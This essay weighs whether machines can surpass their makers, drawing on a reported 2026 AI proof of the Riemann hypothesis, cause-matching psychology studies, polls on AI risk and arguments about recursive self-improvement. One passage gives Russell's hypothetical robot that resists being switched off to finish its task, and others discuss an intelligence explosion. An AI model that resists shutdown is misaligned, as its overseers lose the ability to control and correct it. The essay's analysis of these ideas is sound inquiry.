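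Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a wider family of functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first and hardest shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to $x$ stay below about $x^{1/2}$ throughout ranges of $x$ arbitrarily far out. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would push such a sum above that limit. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would eventually make the sum swing by amounts that grow like $x^{0.6}$. The third rules out zeros to the left of the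 line, because each would have a mirror image to the right.

Alpöge announced another result that day, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. In September an internal OpenAI model had used millions of dollars of computing power to prove that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, proved that it can also happen without the outside force.

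The Riemann proof meets the Mind Matters benchmark in the problem it solves, but whether it was found "independently" remains in doubt. The proof also counters the suspicion that AI's earlier successes were limited to famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), points out that people had named this problem in advance more often than any other.

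### "A mathematician guided the work"

Claude's work in November was joint with Alpöge, who had hoped to solve the problem since his student days and had worked with Claude for months. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz reprints in part, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two very different techniques, which already worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

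Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on functions that are zero many times over at the same point, and it is hard to find anything similar for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would replace one repetition of the zero. Claude suggested that a sum over numbers up to $X$ needed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

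The objection that a mathematician guided the work is therefore correct, and it concerns originality. A person narrowed the search, at least at the beginning, as Mind Matters said a person must. Claude narrowed it further by choosing the length of the chain, and did much of the work in a branch of number theory that Alpöge, one of the people directing it, admits he had not mastered. The objection therefore does not support the everyday claim about skill, because Claude supplied mathematics that Alpöge did not have.

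Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof with a less knowledgeable guide, or with none, but other problems provide some evidence. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. One of OpenAI's results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Terence Tao called the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. A non-mathematician prompted the run that produced the August bound. The most famous result therefore had the most expert guidance, but other results that specialists had failed to obtain needed much less.

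The timeline in Alpöge's announcement begins with one of those October results and ends 41 days later. The total cause of the proof therefore includes mathematics produced by a different company's model. A defender of the causal adequacy principle who counts all of these causes can still trace everything in the proof to a source, but not always to a person.

### A proof that nobody understands

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede object to the result even if every line is correct. They argue that for most of history, a person could prove a theorem only by grasping the ideas that make it true. Others could then learn those ideas, check them, and use them elsewhere. An ordinary proof gives its readers a reason to believe the theorem without having to trust anyone. De Toffoli and Duede want to define a proof as something that people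 can share and understand and that gives them insight, and by this definition 17 million lines of Lean are not a proof.

People understood little of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared, and Alpöge himself had not mastered all of it. He said that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real figure at 60,000. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

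The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage disagreed. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), he asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thinks that having a proof and understanding it used to go together but are now separate. He compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book in the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary library of every possible book, and takes it off the shelf so that everyone can try to read it. He later agreed with a critic that this makes Alpöge sound too passive, and said he did not know how to judge the achievement. The comparison also makes the search sound too easy, since almost all the books in that library are nonsense.

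De Toffoli and Duede's argument is about skill, but it changes the task from establishing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true to helping people understand why it is true. Claude and Alpöge did the first, which no one else had managed in 167 years, but had barely started on the second. The argument does not count against originality, since a proof can contain new ideas that nobody has read yet. It also has little bearing on whether a machine can surpass its makers at finding proofs.

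The lack of understanding may not be permanent, because people can still work out why a result holds after a machine has found it. After the August result, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed Claude's bound by a more intuitive route and then went further. In *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, he told Live Science that Claude had behaved like someone who brings big machines to an archaeological site and pulls out the treasure, whereas people dig carefully because they want to know how it came to be there.

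The ideas in the November proof are much harder to extract. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein has begun writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory with the help of three AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long but still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove to reach the main inequality, so readers have to go back to the Lean code for a full proof.

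## Why the intuition persists, and how it bears on doubts about AI risk

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not persuade everyone that machines can be original. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recalls what a fellow researcher told him at a social gathering six days after the proof was announced. The researcher said that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has independently posed a *question* on a par with the Riemann hypothesis.

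Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who campaigns against the AI race, replies that a problem takes years to acquire that much prestige, whereas the best AI models have been capable of research-level mathematics for less than a year. The standard would also exclude nearly every mathematician who ever lived. He accuses his colleague of moving the goalposts, which may be unfair, because it was Mind Matters that had named solving the Riemann hypothesis as its test, and Häggström doesn't say that his colleague had ever accepted it. Specialists could settle the matter better by rating new problems without knowing who or what posed them.

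People still have doubts of this kind after chess, Go and the Riemann hypothesis, so the doubts probably have some source besides the record of what machines can do. Psychologists have found a habit of thought that may be part of that source.

### Matching causes to effects

Mill thought it a fallacy to assume that causes must resemble their effects. *Consequence-Cause Matching* (LeBoeuf and Norton, 2010) tested whether people expect the size of a cause to match the size of its effect. In one experiment, 129 students read about Adam, whose computer crashed the day before a major paper was due. Half read that Adam's professor refused him an extension, so he failed the class and lost a job offer. The others read that the professor granted the extension and everything turned out well. The students chose between two causes for the crash, a malicious virus affecting computers worldwide and a badly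 installed cooling fan.

The professor's decision came after the crash and could not have affected its cause. But students who read that Adam had lost the job chose the virus more often. Two similar experiments gave similar results:

| Event | Larger cause offered | Smaller cause offered | Chose the larger cause after a large consequence | Chose it after a small consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
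| Computer crash | Worldwide virus | Faulty fan | 73% | 56% |
| Assassination of a president | Conspiracy | Lone gunman | 76% | 54% |
| Disease in a zoo | Bear | Rabbit | 36% | 20% |

In both versions of the zoo experiment, every animal caught the disease, and only the number of deaths differed. Even so, people who read about many deaths were more likely to blame the larger animal.

LeBoeuf and Norton think people match causes to consequences partly because it makes the world seem predictable. In a further experiment, they first had some students write about a time when events surprised them, and others about a time when things went as expected. Among those who wrote about surprise, 44 per cent blamed the virus when Adam lost the job and 20 per cent when he didn't. Among the others, the figures were 43 and 41 per cent, so the matching almost disappeared. Students also blamed the virus less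 often after watching a clip from *The Simpsons* in which tiny actions in the past have huge results (44 per cent, against 59 per cent after another clip), though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

Most of the other differences were only just significant, and the groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The students were also reasoning from an effect back to its cause, like someone who sees a program win at Go and assumes that a Go master must have written it. None of these experiments tested reasoning from cause to effect, as in the everyday claim that a limited designer can only make a limited machine.

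People also tend to think that more complex events need more complex explanations. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) gave 286 people short accounts of events, such as a university having a great year, with either one supporting detail or three. Participants rated how complex a satisfying explanation would need to be on a scale from 1 to 9, averaging 4.95 for one-detail accounts and 5.59 for three-detail accounts. In another experiment, all the accounts were equally long, but participants expected those that mixed good news with bad to need explanations about half a point more complex.

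When people wrote their own explanations, independent raters judged the explanations of three-detail accounts to be slightly more complex, though these contained hardly any more causes (1.29 on average, against 1.26). The effect is modest, and it competes with a preference for simplicity. Lim and Oppenheimer describe an earlier experiment by Tania Lombrozo on the symptoms of imaginary aliens, in which people preferred to explain the symptoms with one disease rather than two unless the two-disease explanation was at least ten times more probable.

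They also cite research in which children as young as six expected a machine that does many different things to have more complicated insides. This expectation is sensible for toys and kitchen appliances, but it would mislead people about a row of cells under rule 54, and it may make natural selection and self-play hard to believe. "Copy it, change it slightly and keep whatever works" is a very short explanation for an eye or a Go champion. Someone who expects the explanation to be as elaborate as the result will suspect that something is missing, such as a brilliant designer.

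### What most made things are like

Experience probably matters at least as much as any bias. In his essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly points out that puppets can't breathe, statues don't reproduce and paintings don't grow. Most of the versions of ourselves that we try to make are inferior to us in many ways. He thinks people have learned from these examples to imagine creation as a kind of leakage, in which some of the maker's genius is lost.

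Some creations do surpass their makers. A novel's characters, for example, can last centuries longer than its author. But such a creation usually surpasses its maker in one respect, and a person remains in charge. A crane can lift more than its driver, but the driver decides what it lifts. Someone could own hundreds of machines without finding one that seemed more capable overall than people, and would have good reason to expect the next machine to be like the others.

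Kelly sees only two explanations for cases in which the greater comes from the lesser, and he finds neither satisfactory. Either the extra ability comes from nothing, or it was in the universe all along, perhaps in some greater mind. Descartes posed the same choice. It leaves out causes that produce an ability without having it, the kind Darwin used to explain eyes. Kelly knows about mutation and selection but says that they explain how greater things arise, not why. It is hard to see what more there is to explain, unless one assumes that a greater effect needs a greater source.

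Kelly also suggests that only minds above some threshold can make better minds. A frog could not invent a mind greater than a frog's, and a chimpanzee probably couldn't invent one greater than a chimpanzee's. Perhaps humans can't either, and can imagine a higher level but not reach it. Von Neumann had also guessed at a threshold, but he thought suitable machines could be above it. When Kelly wrote, his best example of a machine outdoing its makers was Deep Blue, and he called the evidence so far "negative and bleak". AlphaZero and the mathematics of 2026 have since made that judgement out of date, but they don't show whether people could build *every* possible kind of mind, which he also doubted.

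The 2026 online essay that describes intelligence as a search gives a more religious version of the same ranking. Its author, who believes in a Creator, suggests that if people can reach further than any search could, then AI ranks below us, and both rank below whatever made us. Proclus likewise ranked causes above their effects. But the essay also describes people as searchers who, like machines, can find only the answers that exist. That limit gives no reason to expect a machine to find fewer of those answers than we do.

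### Who doubts, and for what reasons

People who are unconcerned about AI are a minority in the United States. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's polling institute asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 per cent. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but the question was only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who thinks the chance is very small might still be somewhat concerned.

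Other polls measure what people think machines can do. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in the spring to compare AI with professionals, both now and in ten years' time. The table gives the shares who thought AI better or worse, leaving out those who said "about equal" or "not sure":

| Task | Better now | Worse now | Better in ten years | Worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
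| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% | 23% |
| Scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 51% | 17% | 45% |

The first two rows count against the idea that most people believe no machine can surpass its makers at anything. People distinguish between tasks and are more doubtful about those that seem to need originality. In the same survey, 52 per cent had little or no trust in AI to create original ideas, while 38 per cent had a fair amount or a great deal. Respondents also expected little to change in ten years.

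The closest anyone came to asking how AI compares with its makers was a YouGov survey in July 2026. *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports that Americans were about evenly divided on whether AI thinks better or worse than the average computer programmer, with "better" ahead by two points. They were more sceptical about questions that require creativity, on which 25 per cent thought AI was better than people and 37 per cent thought it was worse.

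YouGov also regularly surveys Americans on something close to the everyday claim. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) records that one of the statements offered is that robots "will never be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans". In a British YouGov survey, summarised in TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023), 19 per cent said robots will never surpass us and 50 per cent thought they would be able to. But YouGov did not ask why. People might choose "never" because they believe in souls, distrust technology companies, or own phones that often misunderstand them.

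The most useful survey of reasons dates from 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed, and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed:

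| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The comments about control and capability are the most likely to reflect the causal adequacy principle. One person wrote that AI "will only do as programed", which is close to Lovelace's remark. Another thought there was no way a computer could be intelligent enough. At most 47 people, about 4 per cent of everyone asked, made either kind of comment, and some of them meant only that governments could regulate AI or that it had no emotions.

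That figure could be too low, since a person who wrote that AI would not cause extinction may have believed it because they thought machines can't outdo people. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons, and that the sample did not represent the whole population. Newer surveys that ask doubters for their reasons are hard to find. None of the surveys described here asked whether a made thing can surpass its maker, so they don't measure how much doubt about AI risk comes from this intuition.

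### From the intuition to a lack of concern

The intuition could lead someone to be unconcerned about AI risk in several ways. The most direct is to conclude that machines cannot surpass us at all. Game programs and the recent mathematical results have refuted this for particular skills, so a defender has to argue that machines will not surpass us at enough things, or at the things that matter. That may be true of some tasks. In YouGov's spring survey, only 12 per cent of people thought AI was already better than professionals at running a business. But if there was no limit at chess or number theory, the causal adequacy principle gives no reason to expect one in business, so a claim that one exists would need separate evidence.

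A more cautious doubter says that machines surpass us only in speed, and that a chess program is no cleverer than its opponent but has just tried more moves. However, four grandmasters learned ideas from AlphaZero in an experiment, which counts against this view. Speed and judgment are also harder to separate than they seem, since AlphaZero could acquire its judgment only by playing millions of games quickly.

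Even if the claim about speed were true, it would not be very reassuring. A person who thought a thousand times faster than normal would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. People can also copy software, so there could be many such thinkers at once. A company or an army facing them would still have reason to worry, even if each was no wiser than an ordinary person.

Other doubters, like Samuel in his reply to Wiener, accept that machines may be more capable than we are but say that machines have only the aims we gave them. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

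The argument doesn't account for aims that arise from other aims. Nobody told AlphaZero to protect its queen, but it learned to because a player who loses the queen usually loses the game. Samuel had allowed for such "subsidiary intentions", but a programmer who chooses a goal may not foresee them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Even though nobody gave it the aim of staying on, it has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

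Russell's robot is hypothetical, and a real one might be willing to let people switch it off, especially if its designers had trained it to. The example still refutes the inference from "we chose the goal" to "we chose everything the machine will try to do". Researchers have to test real systems to find out how often they develop unwanted aims.

### Whether gains can compound

The last position open to a doubter is to accept that people might build a machine somewhat better than themselves but deny that this improvement could lead to further ones. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, made the classic argument that it could. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better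 machine, which could design a still better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero to make the idea seem less far-fetched. The program's training is a good example of one gain helping to produce the next. But it did not redesign its own training method, as Good's machine would. AlphaZero also improved much less at chess after it overtook Stockfish, about four hours into its nine hours of training.

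The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in 2010, in three steps. First, people will build AI as intelligent as themselves. Second, they or the AI will build something more intelligent, provided they can extend the method that produced the first AI. (Having children also produces human intelligence, but parents can't easily adjust the method to get more of it.) Third, repeating this will eventually produce a system as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed that a disaster or a decision to stop might interrupt the sequence.

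Chalmers's last step depends on an assumption about proportion, that a more intelligent system is better at designing intelligent systems by at least a proportionate amount. A simple sum illustrates why this matters. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points on some scale, and each later gain is $r$ times the one before. After $n$ redesigns the total gain is

$$10\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}).$$

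Suppose a machine's first redesign of itself gains 10 units of ability, and each later gain is $r$ times the one before. If $r$ is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and the total never exceeds 50. If $r$ is 1.1, the total is about 980 after 25 redesigns and keeps growing faster. Both machines improve at every step, but only the second improves without limit. The causal adequacy principle would rule out even the first improvement. If the principle is false, a machine can start improving itself, but its ability may still level off.

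François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize for progress on general intelligence, argued in 2017 that gains in machine intelligence would level off. *Morning Coffee*, a blog post that still recommends his essay, describes it as arguing that an exponential explosion is essentially impossible. Chollet thought that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and tools as much as on a brain, so improving the brain alone would soon stop helping. He also pointed out that of the billions of people who have lived, none has designed an intelligence greater than their own.

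That second argument is the everyday claim about makers, stated as a generalization from experience. But Chollet applied it only to individuals. He expected civilization as a whole to produce machines more intelligent than a person, so he separated the designer from the total cause, much as defenders of the principle do. His argument is weaker against AI systems because, unlike an isolated brain, they can read the scientific literature, use the same computers as their makers, and work in groups, as about 60 copies of Claude did on the zeta function.

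His argument from bottlenecks is stronger. Science already improves its own tools, and it has far more researchers and money than it had a century ago, yet he thinks it advances at a roughly steady pace because the remaining problems get harder. Something similar could happen in AI research. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

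Recent figures from the AI companies are hard to interpret for this reason. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding tool, and that each person produces about eight times as much code as before. But more code does not necessarily improve the next model in proportion. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes Anthropic saying that fully self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". So parts of Good's loop are working, but we cannot tell from these figures whether $r$ is above or below 1.

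Chollet has more recently concentrated on how to build general intelligence. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that making models ever larger has run its course, and that people who believed in it confused memorised skill with real intelligence. He expects progress to come from systems that adapt to new problems and work out their own solutions. Memorisation cannot explain the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no proof to memorise. But the systems that produced that year's mathematical results did not rely on size alone. They also searched for a long time, which is closer to what Chollet recommended. His doubts are about the method and speed of progress, and he does not think people are the upper limit.

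Anyone who rejects the explosion also has to consider where the sequence levels off. In the example with $r = 0.8$, the machine ends up 50 points above where it started. If it began at the level of its designers, it could end up well beyond them without any explosion.

### Capability and danger

Greater capability does not by itself make a machine dangerous. AlphaZero is far better at chess than any person, but it can only choose moves. A capable system becomes a threat when it or its user has a harmful aim and the means to act on it, and other people can't stop it in time. So someone could accept that machines will surpass us at everything without fearing them much, because they expect testing, regulation or competition between systems to prevent harm. Others think the danger is real but that climate change or nuclear war should come first, which was the most common kind of reason in the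 2023 survey. Refuting the causal adequacy principle would not change these people's minds, because their views don't depend on it.

People who hold the intuition may still worry about AI. A virus has no intelligence, yet it can kill millions of people. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that two thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it lacks sufficient control and regulation. A person could have all of these worries and still believe that no machine will ever outdo the people who built it.
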